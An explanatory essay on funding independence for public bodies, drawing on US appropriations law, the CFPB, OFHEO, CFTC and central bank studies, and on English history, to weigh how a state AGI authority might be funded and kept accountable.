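# Funding independence: public bodies that pay their own way, and what this means for a state AGI authority

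## How public bodies are paid for and who can stop the money

A public body has funding independence if it can pay for its work without asking a legislature for money every year. Most government agencies do not have it. But central banks mostly fund themselves from what they earn on investments and loans, many financial regulators charge the firms they supervise, and some countries support a public broadcaster with a charge on households. Supporters of these arrangements want to stop politicians from using the budget to sway decisions that should rest on expertise or editorial judgment. Critics reply that officials have little reason to listen if they never have to ask for money.

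The same choice faces any government that sets up an authority to license and inspect the most advanced AI, or that decides to build such AI itself. If the technology reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, the companies that a public authority supervises and the politicians who fund it will both have good reason to try to control it. AI authorities have little history to study, but older institutions have plenty. The American ones are especially instructive because missing a budget vote there has abrupt consequences.

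### What an appropriation is

American budget law starts from the Constitution's Appropriations Clause: "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ..." (*Article 1, Section 9, Clause 7*, University of Chicago Press, 2000). The second half of the clause, which gets less attention, requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money" from time to time.

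An appropriation is a law, not a sum of cash. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court defined it as a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending from that source for a stated purpose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, explains in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) that an appropriation gives officials legal authority to take on obligations and pay them, within limits of purpose, time and amount.

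The first general appropriation act, of September 29, 1789, had all of these parts in a few lines. The money was to come from payments by the states and duties on imports and shipping. Congress allowed up to $216,000 for the civil government, $137,000 for the department of war, $190,000 for old Treasury warrants and $96,000 for pensions to invalids, all for that one year.

The one-year limit was a choice, because the Constitution limits only army funding to two years at a time and, as the Supreme Court observed, sets no explicit time limit on money for anything else. The American clause grew out of an older English dispute over rulers with their own income. The Crown had hereditary revenues, and Parliament had little claim to direct how the king spent them. Parliament's leverage came from the taxes the king had to request, and it eventually took the hereditary revenues away.

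### Six ways to fund a public body

*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) compares eight federal financial regulators, which together use every method of funding except the advance appropriation. An advance appropriation becomes available one or more fiscal years after the year that the budget law covers (Congressional Research Service, *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*). Veterans' programs are the main American example. The House's 2025 bill for the Department of Veterans Affairs contained $376.47 billion in advance appropriations for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2025 Appropriations*).

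| Type of funding | Example | Source of the money | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Commodity Futures Trading Commission | General Treasury revenue | Money stops at the end of the year |
| Advance appropriation | Department of Veterans Affairs (part of its budget) | General Treasury revenue, granted a year or more early | The next year's money is safe; later money is not |
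| Standing appropriation | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | A draw on the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a legal ceiling | Money continues |
| Fees | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Charges on the banks it supervises | Money continues |
| Earmarked charge | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Deposit insurance premiums | Money continues |
| Earnings on assets | Federal Reserve | Mainly interest on government and mortgage-backed securities | Money continues |

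The rows overlap because, in GAO's classification, a lasting law that lets an agency keep and spend its receipts is a form of permanent, or standing, appropriation. When officials and journalists describe a body as "outside appropriations", they usually mean outside the *annual* process. A statute still authorizes the money, and the legislature can rewrite that statute. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the CFPB rested on this broader meaning of "appropriation".

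Fees alone do not make a body independent either. The law on national parks lets the Interior Department spend the entrance fees it collects without further approval from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency also collects a fee, for checking that vehicles and engines comply with the rules, but cannot spend the proceeds until Congress appropriates them. Similarly, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, raises its money from the industry but needs a vote of Congress each year before it can spend any of it, apart from a $100 million reserve fund. Because of this dependence on Congress, the SEC belongs in the first row of the table, even though it charges fees.

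### The legislature that grants and the executive that releases

A public body may need protection from both the legislature, which grants its money, and the executive (in the United States, the president and the departments), which helps shape the budget request and releases the money. Since 1921, the US president has submitted a single national budget, and the law has restricted agencies from taking their own proposals to Congress. An executive that dislikes an agency can therefore request less money for it or withhold money Congress has already granted, which is called impoundment.

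The annual vote gives Congress power over the executive as well as over each agency. Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, describes it as the main check on the executive branch in the traditional understanding of American budget law. Officials respect what Congress intended because Congress can cut their money, or attach conditions to it, in the next annual vote. Bagenstos adds that President Trump's challenge to the power of the purse has heavily strained this understanding.

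Taking an agency out of the annual appropriations process therefore removes Congress's yearly control over its money, but may leave the president's control over the agency unchanged. In the autumn of 2025, as Congress headed for a missed funding deadline, the CFPB, which enforces consumer protection law in lending and banking, told its staff that it would keep operating because its money did not depend on the vote. But its activity had already shrunk sharply after the president took control of it earlier that year (Reuters, 2025). Most of the staff were being paid for not working. Their acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget director, had told them to "stand down" in February, according to National Mortgage News' *What banks need to know about this government shutdown*. Congress could not cut off the bureau's money by failing to act, but for the moment this made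 very little difference to consumers.

### What happens when nobody acts

What protection standing money does give comes from the default outcome: what happens to a body's money if the legislature does nothing.

Under annual funding, Congress divides most agencies' money among twelve bills. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass each bill, and the president must sign it, before the fiscal year begins on October 1. If the bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which extends existing funding levels for weeks or months. If it passes neither, the authority to spend expires, and the Antideficiency Act obliges agencies to suspend nonessential operations, as Trapnell (2026) explains in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Some employees go home, while others keep working without immediate pay. Either chamber can therefore stop the money by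 failing to agree, without a vote to close any agency.

Under standing funding, the money continues if Congress and the president fail to agree. An opponent who wants to stop it has to get a repeal through both chambers and signed by the president. If the president vetoes the repeal, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. A president with the reliable support of 34 senators can therefore preserve a standing appropriation even if the rest of Congress wants to repeal it.

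The votes of 2025 show how much the default matters. On September 19, with eleven days of funding left, the House passed a stopgap bill by 217 to 212. It would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. The Senate rejected it the same day by 44 to 48, CBS News reported in *House-passed GOP funding bill fails in Senate*. On September 30 and again on October 1, 55 senators voted for the bill and 45 against. It still failed, because Senate rules let a minority block most legislation unless 60 senators vote to move forward. The Washington Times (2025) reported a government shutdown. The money ran out even though a majority in each chamber had voted to continue it. In early November, with the shutdown about to become the longest on record, the fourteenth attempt failed by 54 to 44 (Worcester, 2025, *Shutdown to become longest ever; Senate rejects funding plan a 14th time*).

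If the same 55 senators had wanted to end the FDIC's power to fund itself from premiums, and the same 45 had wanted to keep it, an ordinary bill would have faced the same 60-vote barrier and the FDIC would have gone on collecting. A similar attempt had already failed. On June 8, 2017, the House passed a bill to bring the FDIC, the Comptroller's office, two other regulators and the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy into the annual appropriations process. The Senate never took it up, according to the Congressional Research Service, and all of them kept their funding.

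The effect was visible on the first day of the 2025 shutdown. The SEC's trading and markets division could not review pending filings, which threatened to delay a batch of new investment products (Kitco, 2025). The Federal Reserve and the FDIC carried on as normal. They issued a statement reminding banks that they could still make loans that typically require flood insurance, because the federal flood insurance program had largely closed (Deccan Herald, 2025). If the 2017 bill had become law, the FDIC would also have needed Congress to approve its funding that autumn.

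This protection has limits. It preserves only what a body already has, so a regulator whose ceiling is too low must win a vote to raise it, against the same obstacles that otherwise protect its funding. A party that holds both chambers and the presidency can also change a standing appropriation if it cares enough. It may not need 60 senators, because a special budget procedure called reconciliation lets certain tax and spending measures pass the Senate by simple majority.

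Still, inaction is a real threat, since annual funding lapsed twice in the first months of 2026. In January, Congress had failed to pass six of the spending bills. It closed that gap on February 3 for every department except Homeland Security, whose funding ran out on February 14 and did not return until April 30. Anyone who can stop the money can also ask for something in return for letting it through. The current stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Trapnell reports that four senators want any extension to bar the use of the money for the war against Iran.

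### Four questions to ask of any body

Four questions are more useful for comparing institutions than labels such as "self-funded" and "independent", which leave out too much. The first is who sets the amount. Congress sets it for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, while the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Comptroller's office set their own annual budgets, as the Atlanta Fed points out. The CFPB falls in between, because its director decides what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a ceiling that the Congressional Research Service put at $823 million for fiscal year 2025. Each new director inherits this discretion. The bureau's spending fell by nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2019 and then rose by 40 percent by 2023, following changes of administration, with no annual vote of Congress on either change.

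A regulator that charges banks depends on there being banks to charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from Federal Reserve income that would generally go to the Treasury, so it costs the public as much as if Congress had appropriated the money from general revenue. Neither the CFPB nor the Federal Reserve needs an annual vote in Congress for its funding, but the CFPB does not pay its own way as the Federal Reserve does.

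Under annual funding, either chamber of Congress can withhold the money, and on most bills so can 41 senators. In some cases the president can too, as can the head of an agency where the law provides the money only at the head's request. A funding design can prevent one of these parties from withholding the money while still allowing another to do so.

The last question is who checks how the money is spent, which is the subject of the neglected second half of the Appropriations Clause. Bodies outside the annual process may still be inspected. GAO audits the CFPB's financial statements every year and reports the results to Congress, and the bureau's director answers questions about the budget at hearings twice a year. But an audit of financial statements tests whether the accounts are accurate and the internal controls sound, not whether the work was worth the money. An appropriations committee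 that decides it was not can refuse the next payment, which an auditor cannot do.

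## The case for money that politicians cannot cut

Supporters of independent funding want to take away a budget committee's power to refuse the next payment. They do not argue that officials should answer to nobody. They object that an annual vote on money gives anyone who dislikes a decision an easy, quiet way to change it. Metzger (2011) points out in *Designing Agency Independence* that the right structure for an agency depends on what it should be independent from. Supporters of independent funding want independence from budget committees and the firms that lobby them.

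### How a budget threat works

The argument starts with work whose harms come before its benefits. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing and hiring slow within months, while lower inflation may arrive only after the next election. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, showed that even a patient government can end up with too much inflation. Suppose that inflation of π does harm that the government values at π²/2, while inflation above the rate people expected, πᵉ, brings a temporary gain in jobs worth b(π − πᵉ). Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b. But people can work this out too, so they expect b, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the typical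 voter does.

Giving a decision to an independent body achieves little if politicians can still punish the person who makes it. In *Central Bank Financial Strength, Transparency, and Policy Credibility*, Stella (2005) argues that a central bank's finances must match its tasks and risks, and treats financial independence as a basic support for its credibility. If people suspect the bank will soon need a favor from the government, they have less reason to believe it will raise rates when the government objects.

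Regulation adds a second problem. The cost of a strict rule falls on a few firms that know what they will lose, while the benefit goes to millions of people who may never notice it. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, starts from this one-sided pressure and looks for ways to design an agency that can withstand it. Wilmarth (2012), in *Misguided Quest to Undermine the CFPB*, reports that the American financial sector, including insurers and property firms, spent $5.1 billion on lobbyists and election campaigns from 1998 to 2008. A budget subcommittee is a good place to apply such pressure because it has few members, its decision is one number in a long bill, and a member can hold that number down without voting against safe banks or honest lending.

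The threat of a budget cut can influence an agency even if no cut is made. An agency head planning a politically awkward inspection knows that the company's allies will vote on next year's staffing budget. Even a conscientious official may drop the inspection if doing so saves fifty examiners' jobs, and think the trade sensible. Outsiders see no conflict, and the budget stays level. The last step of the argument is therefore hard to test, because an agency that gave way can have the same budget history as one that was never threatened. Most of the evidence comes from cases where the fight became public.

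Carrigan and Poole (2015) add that independence makes policy more durable and encourages staff to develop deeper expertise. They also say it weakens accountability and increases the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve a private interest or a ruling group instead of its legal purpose. Barkow and Wilmarth, by contrast, recommend independence as a defense against capture.

### The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

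The agency supporters cite most is the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which Congress created in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies buy home loans from lenders, and before 2008 they were private, with government charters and an implicit government subsidy. Fannie Mae lobbied to make OFHEO depend on annual appropriations, according to a book by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner that Sovern quotes on a consumer law blog. They wrote that OFHEO "would have to beg for money to operate."

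Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for OFHEO through a levy, but the agency could collect only as much as Congress had appropriated, as OFHEO (2008) explained in a budget announcement. A smaller budget therefore saved taxpayers no money, because the two companies kept the difference.

In the mid-1990s OFHEO had about $15 million a year. Its director asked for another $857,000 to hire analysts and examiners, even though members of Congress had already balked at the request, American Banker reported in *Given Opening, Housing Agency Regulator Makes Budget Pitch*. A House subcommittee later cut a White House request for the agency again, although administrations of both parties had accepted that it needed more money, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Again Cuts Down White House Budget Request*. When OFHEO wanted to examine the accounting at Fannie Mae and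 Freddie Mac, it had to wait for appropriators to decide whether to pay for the work.

But Congress also gave OFHEO extra money for specific work. After Freddie Mac restated its earnings by $5 billion, Congress approved $4.5 million toward investigations of the two companies (National Mortgage News, *OFHEO may get more for GSE probes*). In fiscal year 2007 a stopgap law froze the agency's budget at $60 million, and its director warned of a $7.5 million shortfall. Congress then added $6.1 million for litigation against former executives, which was consuming a quarter of the budget (National Mortgage News, *OFHEO spending heavily on litigation*). By then OFHEO's budget was more than four times what it had been when the previous decade's disputes began.

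OFHEO also had weak legal powers, so nobody can say how much of its poor record was due to its budget. Congress partly blamed the budget. Richard Baker, a Republican congressman who led the push for a stronger regulator, said in 2005 that OFHEO "historically has been impaired" by having to come to Congress for its funding. In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which charges the companies directly and needs no annual vote in Congress. The government took control of both companies that September, too soon for secure funding to have made any difference.

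Two years later, Congress relied on this history when it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the crisis. In *Senate Report 111-176* (2010), the U.S. Senate Banking Committee described OFHEO's experience as a "hard learned lesson" and called funding outside the appropriations process "absolutely essential" for any financial regulator. The House had proposed to fund the new consumer regulator partly through appropriations and partly through charges on the industry. Congress chose the Senate's plan, which drew the money from the Federal Reserve.

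The politics of these two laws give reason to be wary of both supporters and opponents of secure funding. Wilmarth shows that large banks, which competed with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, campaigned for those companies to have a regulator whose funding Congress could not cut. The financial industry and several members of Congress who had backed that arrangement then demanded annual appropriations for the CFPB, which would regulate the banks themselves. Wilmarth concludes that they objected to the bureau's mission, not its structure. That seems right, but it also suggests that people favor secure funding when they expect to like what the agency does.

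### More work without the money to do it

The motive is clearer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Dodd-Frank added swaps to its work, which are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The CFTC told Congress that the swaps market was eight times the size of the futures market it already oversaw, and that the futures market had grown fivefold since the 1990s. The agency's staff was only 10 percent larger than at its peak in that decade.

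The CFTC estimated that it needed about 398 more people to carry out the new law, and the White House budget office agreed. For fiscal year 2012 the president requested $308 million, and Congress provided $205.3 million, or two-thirds. Wilmarth reports that after winning the House in 2010, Republican leaders announced plans to delay the new rules by restricting the budgets of the CFTC and the SEC. By December 2011 the two agencies had missed 71 of 95 deadlines for rules on derivatives, the class of contracts that includes swaps, though they might have missed some of those deadlines even with full funding.

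The CFTC's funding reached $250 million in fiscal year 2015 and stayed there. In 2017 the agency's acting chairman, a Republican, asked for $281.5 million, while the Republican president proposed $250 million again. Legislators could see the gap because a special provision lets the CFTC send its own estimate straight to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *When an Agency's Budget Request Does Not Match the President's Request*. But a senior member of the House subcommittee said the panel would focus on the president's figure, according to Roll Call's *Commodities Agency Gets Cool Reception on Funding Bump Request* (2017). Sharon Bowen, the only other commissioner in office, thought even $281.5 million was too low, but she did not formally oppose the request because her opposition would have blocked it altogether.

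The CFTC's opponents could weaken it without cutting its budget, by keeping the budget from growing as fast as its duties. A standing appropriation fixed at the 2010 level would have done the same damage. The power to decide how much to collect, which OFHEO's successor received, would have helped.

### What studies of central banks have measured

There is far more data on central banks than on two American regulators. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) scores central bank laws from 0 to 1 for independence and compares the scores with inflation in 134 countries between 1972 and 2023. Its main model predicts each year's inflation from the previous year's score and inflation in the previous four years, adjusting for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes.

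Because inflation persists, a reform keeps lowering it after the first year. In advanced economies, raising the score from 0 to 1 lowers the adjusted measure of inflation by 2.39 points at first. About 65 percent of any change in inflation carries over from one year to the next, so the long-run effect is 2.39 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or roughly 6.8 points. A more realistic reform, from 0.25 to 0.75, has half that effect, which lowers ordinary annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points. The estimate for developing countries is about 10 points. The full effect takes around ten years.

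Such results may partly reflect what voters already wanted. A public that hates inflation may create an independent central bank but would have kept inflation low without one. The Congressional Research Service raises this objection in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to address it by using a country's earlier laws, its neighbors' laws and its participation in International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending programs to predict how independent its central bank is. They find similar results, but their method does not fully rule out the objection because an IMF program can also lower inflation directly.

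The larger problem is that these scores depend very little on who controls the budget. The index has 42 criteria in six equally weighted groups, including who appoints the governor and whether the bank may lend to the government. One group, financial independence, is the average of twelve items in the QoG Institute's *Central Bank's Financial independence*. Only one of the twelve is whether the central bank approves its own annual budget, so it makes up 1/72 of the total score. The estimates support independence as a combination of features, and a country could have most of them while its legislature still approved the central bank's spending.

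In *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024) found that the most widely used index, published in 1992, leaves out how the bank's budget is set. Their new index includes budgetary independence from the legislature as one of ten measures. They based the weights on a survey of 87 respondents, mostly central bank governors and general counsels, who know how pressure works but have an interest in the answer. So far the new index describes laws and does not show whether they lower inflation.

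Other studies look at the strength of central banks' balance sheets. Stella and Klueh (2008), in *Central Bank Financial Strength and Policy Performance*, found lower inflation where central banks were financially stronger. SUERF's *Do hawks sit on stronger branches* reports, on limited data, that better-capitalized central banks generally raised rates more decisively in response to the same inflation overshoot in 2021 and 2022. But Pinter found no general link between financial strength and inflation, and concluded that what matters is the government's capacity to support the bank. Even a firm result would not settle the argument about annual votes, because financial strength is different from control over the budget. A well-capitalized bank may still need its budget approved, and one that sets its own budget may be losing money.

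### When the argument applies, and whether it covers AI

Bank regulators that did not depend on an annual vote for their money still differed in how tough they were. From late 2009 the FDIC wanted several large banks to raise $1 in new common stock for every $2 of government capital they repaid. The Comptroller's office pushed for much easier terms, and the Federal Reserve was in between. Wilmarth attributes the FDIC's toughness to its clear mission and to its funding from premiums that almost no bank can avoid, whereas the Comptroller's office relies on fees from banks that can switch to another regulator. The FDIC also pays depositors when a bank fails, which would give it a reason to be strict however it raised its money.

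The argument for secure funding therefore depends on three conditions. The body needs a narrow mandate, so that it does not settle broad political questions without supervision. Its results must be measurable, so that a legislature that has given up the budget vote can still judge its work. And its income should not depend on what it decides. Central banks come close to meeting the first two. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe central bank independence as a narrow reform aimed at a distinct objective, inflation, and anyone can look up the inflation rate.

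An AGI authority could meet the first condition if its law named a short list of dangers, such as help with building biological weapons. It would fail if it also had to weigh jobs, copyright and national competitiveness, because voters have a right to a say in those choices. A legislature could also meet the condition on income by funding the authority through a formula that draws on general tax revenue. License fees from a handful of AI companies would not meet this condition, since refusing a license could cost the authority part of its budget.

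An AGI authority's success would be harder to measure than a central bank's, because its most important job would be to prevent disasters. Ten years without one could be the result of skilled inspectors, careful companies or luck. Legislators could count inspections, or check whether the authority's forecasts of what a new model could do proved correct after release, but those figures would show effort and competence rather than how much danger the authority had prevented. The same problem would make its budget easy to cut, since people are unlikely to miss a safeguard against an accident that has never occurred. The authority would therefore have an unusually strong claim to protected money, even though it would find it unusually hard to prove that it deserved to keep it.

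## Two objections: lost accountability and weak protection

Some critics think independent funding protects public bodies too well, because officials who never have to ask for money can ignore elected politicians. Others think it hardly protects them at all, because whoever chooses the head of a public body in effect decides how the money is spent. Both objections can apply to the same agency, since a president who chooses its head can still control an agency that doesn't depend on Congress for money.

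### The king who stopped asking

The accountability objection is that every public body should depend on elected legislators for its money. Charles I of England is the classic warning. Earlier kings had received the main customs duties for life at the start of their reigns, but in 1625 the House of Commons offered them to Charles for only one year. He collected them without its consent. In 1629, after quarrels over religion, war and forced loans, he dissolved Parliament and ruled for eleven years without calling another.

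Charles stretched old royal rights to raise money. By custom, a king could order coastal towns to supply ships, or money instead, in an emergency. Charles demanded this "ship money" in peacetime in 1634, extended it to inland counties in 1635 and renewed it year after year, until it was close to a general tax. At its height it brought in about £200,000 a year. John Hampden, a landowner who had sat in Parliament, refused to pay 20 shillings of it. In 1638 the judges ruled against him by seven to five, largely because they thought the king could decide for himself when the country was in danger.

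When the Scots rebelled against Charles's religious policy, ship money could not pay for an army, and in 1640 he had to summon Parliament. Members refused to vote him money until he answered their grievances. They outlawed ship money in 1641, and civil war broke out the next year.

The reign of his son James II is less famous but a more relevant warning for anyone writing a funding law. In 1685 a friendly Parliament granted James customs and excise duties for life. Trade was growing, so the duties brought in far more than members had expected. James sent Parliament home that November and never met it again before he lost his throne in 1688. Parliament granted his successors the customs for only four years, and it has met every year since 1689.

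This history supports legislative control over money more clearly than it supports a yearly vote on every agency. In its 2024 ruling on the CFPB's funding, the Supreme Court noted that Parliament later assigned most revenue to particular purposes for limited periods, but some of its grants had no time limit. Charles was collecting taxes that no legislature had approved, whereas a regulator with a standing appropriation spends money under a law that the legislature passed.

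### Madison and the power to refuse

James Madison drew a broader lesson in *Federalist* 58, one of the newspaper essays that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. He called control over the government's money "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. Writing in February 1788, he was answering the worry that the Senate would stop the House of Representatives from growing with the population. Madison replied that the House could force senators to agree, because it alone could propose the money on which the government ran. In England, he wrote, a weak assembly had used this control over money to reduce the Crown's power.

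Shutting down the whole government would also hurt those who threaten to do it, and Madison asked whether the House might back down before the Senate. He guessed that senators would back down first because they were few, conspicuous and in office for longer, and so had more at stake in the government's survival. Modern shutdowns are also contests over who backs down first, though Madison did not foresee a Senate in which 41 members can block a funding bill.

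The yearly vote has also shaped how judges treat public spending, as *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* describes. Courts have mostly stayed out of spending disputes and tolerated very broad grants of discretion, because Congress can correct a misuse within a year by cutting funds or adding a rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids or requires a particular policy. An agency that leaves the annual process may keep its broad discretion without this yearly check.

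### What one Congress can do to the next

Critics of standing appropriations argue that these laws come close to binding later Congresses, even though a later Congress can repeal them. Suppose that one party holds Congress and the presidency, creates an agency and gives it permanent funding. Two years later, a party that campaigned against the agency wins the House. The new majority can neither refuse the money nor bargain over it.

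The lenders who challenged the CFPB's funding turned this into a constitutional claim, arguing that each chamber of Congress must periodically be able to block an agency's money by doing nothing. The Supreme Court rejected the claim over Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, pointing out that the First Congress had put no time limit on money for the Customs Service and the Post Office. The ruling that the arrangement is constitutional leaves open whether it is wise.

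Defenders usually reply that Congress can still repeal the law. But repealing a law can be harder than passing it, as Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in a concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the president's power to fire officials. A president who gains power from a law has a strong reason to veto its repeal, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to take back what it gave away by a simple majority. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect". He was writing about powers rather than money, and he named appropriations as the most notable tool Congress still has for influencing how a president uses those powers. If Congress has also given the agency permanent funding, it has lost most of that tool too.

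But the law that created the agency passed both chambers, and a president signed it. If one chamber can withhold the agency's funding, it can in practice repeal that law alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against clauses that let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had written nearly 300 such clauses by then. Annual funding gives each chamber a lawful way to do something similar.

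Nearly three-quarters of federal spending, including Social Security pensions and interest on the debt, also continues without an annual vote, and few people call it undemocratic. But pension law fixes what each person receives, while the head of a regulator chooses whom to investigate and which rules to write. The accountability objection is therefore strong when a body has vague duties and a high funding ceiling, and much weaker when the law gives it a narrow task and a modest sum.

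### Who chooses the person in charge

The other group of critics considers most of this argument irrelevant, because a politician who controls the head of an agency has no need to cut its budget. At the CFPB, for example, a new head can ask for less money, or take the full amount but drop the lawsuits and cancel the inspections. Guaranteed money can even make matters worse, because a head who turns the agency against the president's opponents doesn't have to fear that Congress will refuse to pay for it.

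Independence in law can differ from independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, who published the 1992 index of central bank laws, also counted how often each bank changed its governor. Frequent changes suggest that governors leave when governments want them to. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentina changed its governor almost once a year. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. In developing countries, turnover predicted inflation much better than the law did, although high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. Athanasopoulos and colleagues, using data up to 2023, find that the laws do matter in developing countries, so the gap between law and practice may have narrowed.

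Regulators show the same gap between formal and actual independence. In 2007, Martino Maggetti compared sixteen regulators in Western Europe and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In the United States, Congress never prohibited presidents from firing SEC members at will, as Gorsuch observed, yet the members were generally independent in practice. That independence rested on custom, which lasts only as long as presidents respect it.

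### The rulings on who can be fired

The Supreme Court has made this objection much stronger in the United States. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress require good cause for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Congress later gave similar protection to members of dozens of commissions.

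*Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) narrowed the exception. The CFPB had a single director, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down that protection by five votes to four but left the rest of the bureau intact, including its funding. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that funding from outside the annual appropriations process made the problem worse, because the president could not use the budget to influence the director. In 2021 the Court reached the same result for OFHEO's successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, according to Ballotpedia.

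*Trump v. Slaughter* ended most of the remaining legal protection against removal on June 29, 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld his power to fire them by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises the president's power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies or sues them in federal court, so the president must be able to fire the people who run it. The president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

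Roberts quoted a 2001 article that Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent, wrote before she became a justice. She argued that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. It seems equally likely that when the president can fire an agency's head and Congress has given up its annual vote on the agency's funding, the president gains the authority that Congress loses.

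The Court made one exception the same day, in the case of Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. The accusation came from the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, an agency whose own secure funding had not kept it independent of the White House.

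In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal, because the national banks of 1791 and 1816 were also outside presidential control. A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed. The majority also required a substantial reason for dismissal, but did not fully define that standard or decide whether Trump had met it.

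Roberts cited the Federal Reserve's control of its own budget as part of the case for that high threshold, though six years earlier he had counted similar budgetary freedom against the CFPB. The difference is the Federal Reserve's historical origins, which no new agency can acquire. He also reasoned about threats much as supporters of protected budgets do. If any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, he argued, governors would know it when they voted.

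The ruling has kept Cook in her job but has not ended the pressure on her. The administration has set a hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Her lawyers declined to send her before the committee considering her dismissal and called the outcome predetermined, ABC News reported in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has not needed to touch the Federal Reserve's money to apply this pressure.

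An American AGI authority would probably not get the same exception. It would write rules for AI companies and sue those that break them, and the Court has called both activities executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that any further exception may depend on a precedent from the founding era, and the First Congress set up nothing like an AI regulator. Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts, two options that the Congressional Research Service lists. Such rules could stop a president's appointees from misusing the authority, but they could not make unwilling appointees carry out inspections.

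Funding can still matter. A rule against firing OFHEO's director would not have paid for more examiners. Secure funding can also outlast a hostile agency head, as when the CFPB's spending recovered after 2019 without a vote in Congress.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

The disagreement is partly about how much democracy should give way to expertise, which evidence can't settle. But supporters of protected funding and both groups of critics also disagree on empirical questions.

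Critics concerned about accountability think annual budgets mainly keep officials faithful to what Congress wanted, while supporters of independent funding think they mainly let firms and their allies distort decisions that the law gave to someone else. Spending laws are evidence on this question because they show which policies legislators have used the budget to change, and in whose favor.

The two groups of critics also disagree about whether standing funding protects a body from hostile politicians. Those worried about accountability assume that it does, and object for that reason, while those who focus on appointments expect the protection to fail as soon as an opponent takes charge. The most severe American test has been the CFPB since 2025, and public broadcasters and foreign central banks have also been tested.

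A spending cap combined with regular audits might serve the same purpose as the annual vote. Legislators could then limit a body and learn what it does without threatening its payroll, and the accountability objection would be much weaker. That depends on whether anyone sets the cap at a sensible level and whether a bad audit has consequences.

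## What the Supreme Court decided about the CFPB's funding in 2024

When Congress created the CFPB in 2010, the bureau's opponents failed to put it on an annual budget. In 2018, two associations of lenders sued, arguing that the Constitution required one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress has to do very little before a public body may spend public money.

### The payday loan case

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that is usually due on the borrower's next payday, often repaid by letting the lender withdraw from the borrower's bank account. If the account is empty, the withdrawal fails, the borrower may owe a fee, and the lender can try again the same day. In November 2017 the CFPB issued a rule barring lenders from trying again after two failures in a row unless the borrower gave new permission.

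The two associations sued in April 2018, objecting to the bureau's reasoning, the director's protection from dismissal, and the funding. A district court in Texas rejected every argument in 2021. In October 2022 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed with the district court on everything except the funding. Judge Cory Wilson, in *Community Financial Services Association of America v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2022), found that the bureau had good grounds for calling repeated withdrawals unfair, but struck down the rule because he thought the bureau's funding was unconstitutional.

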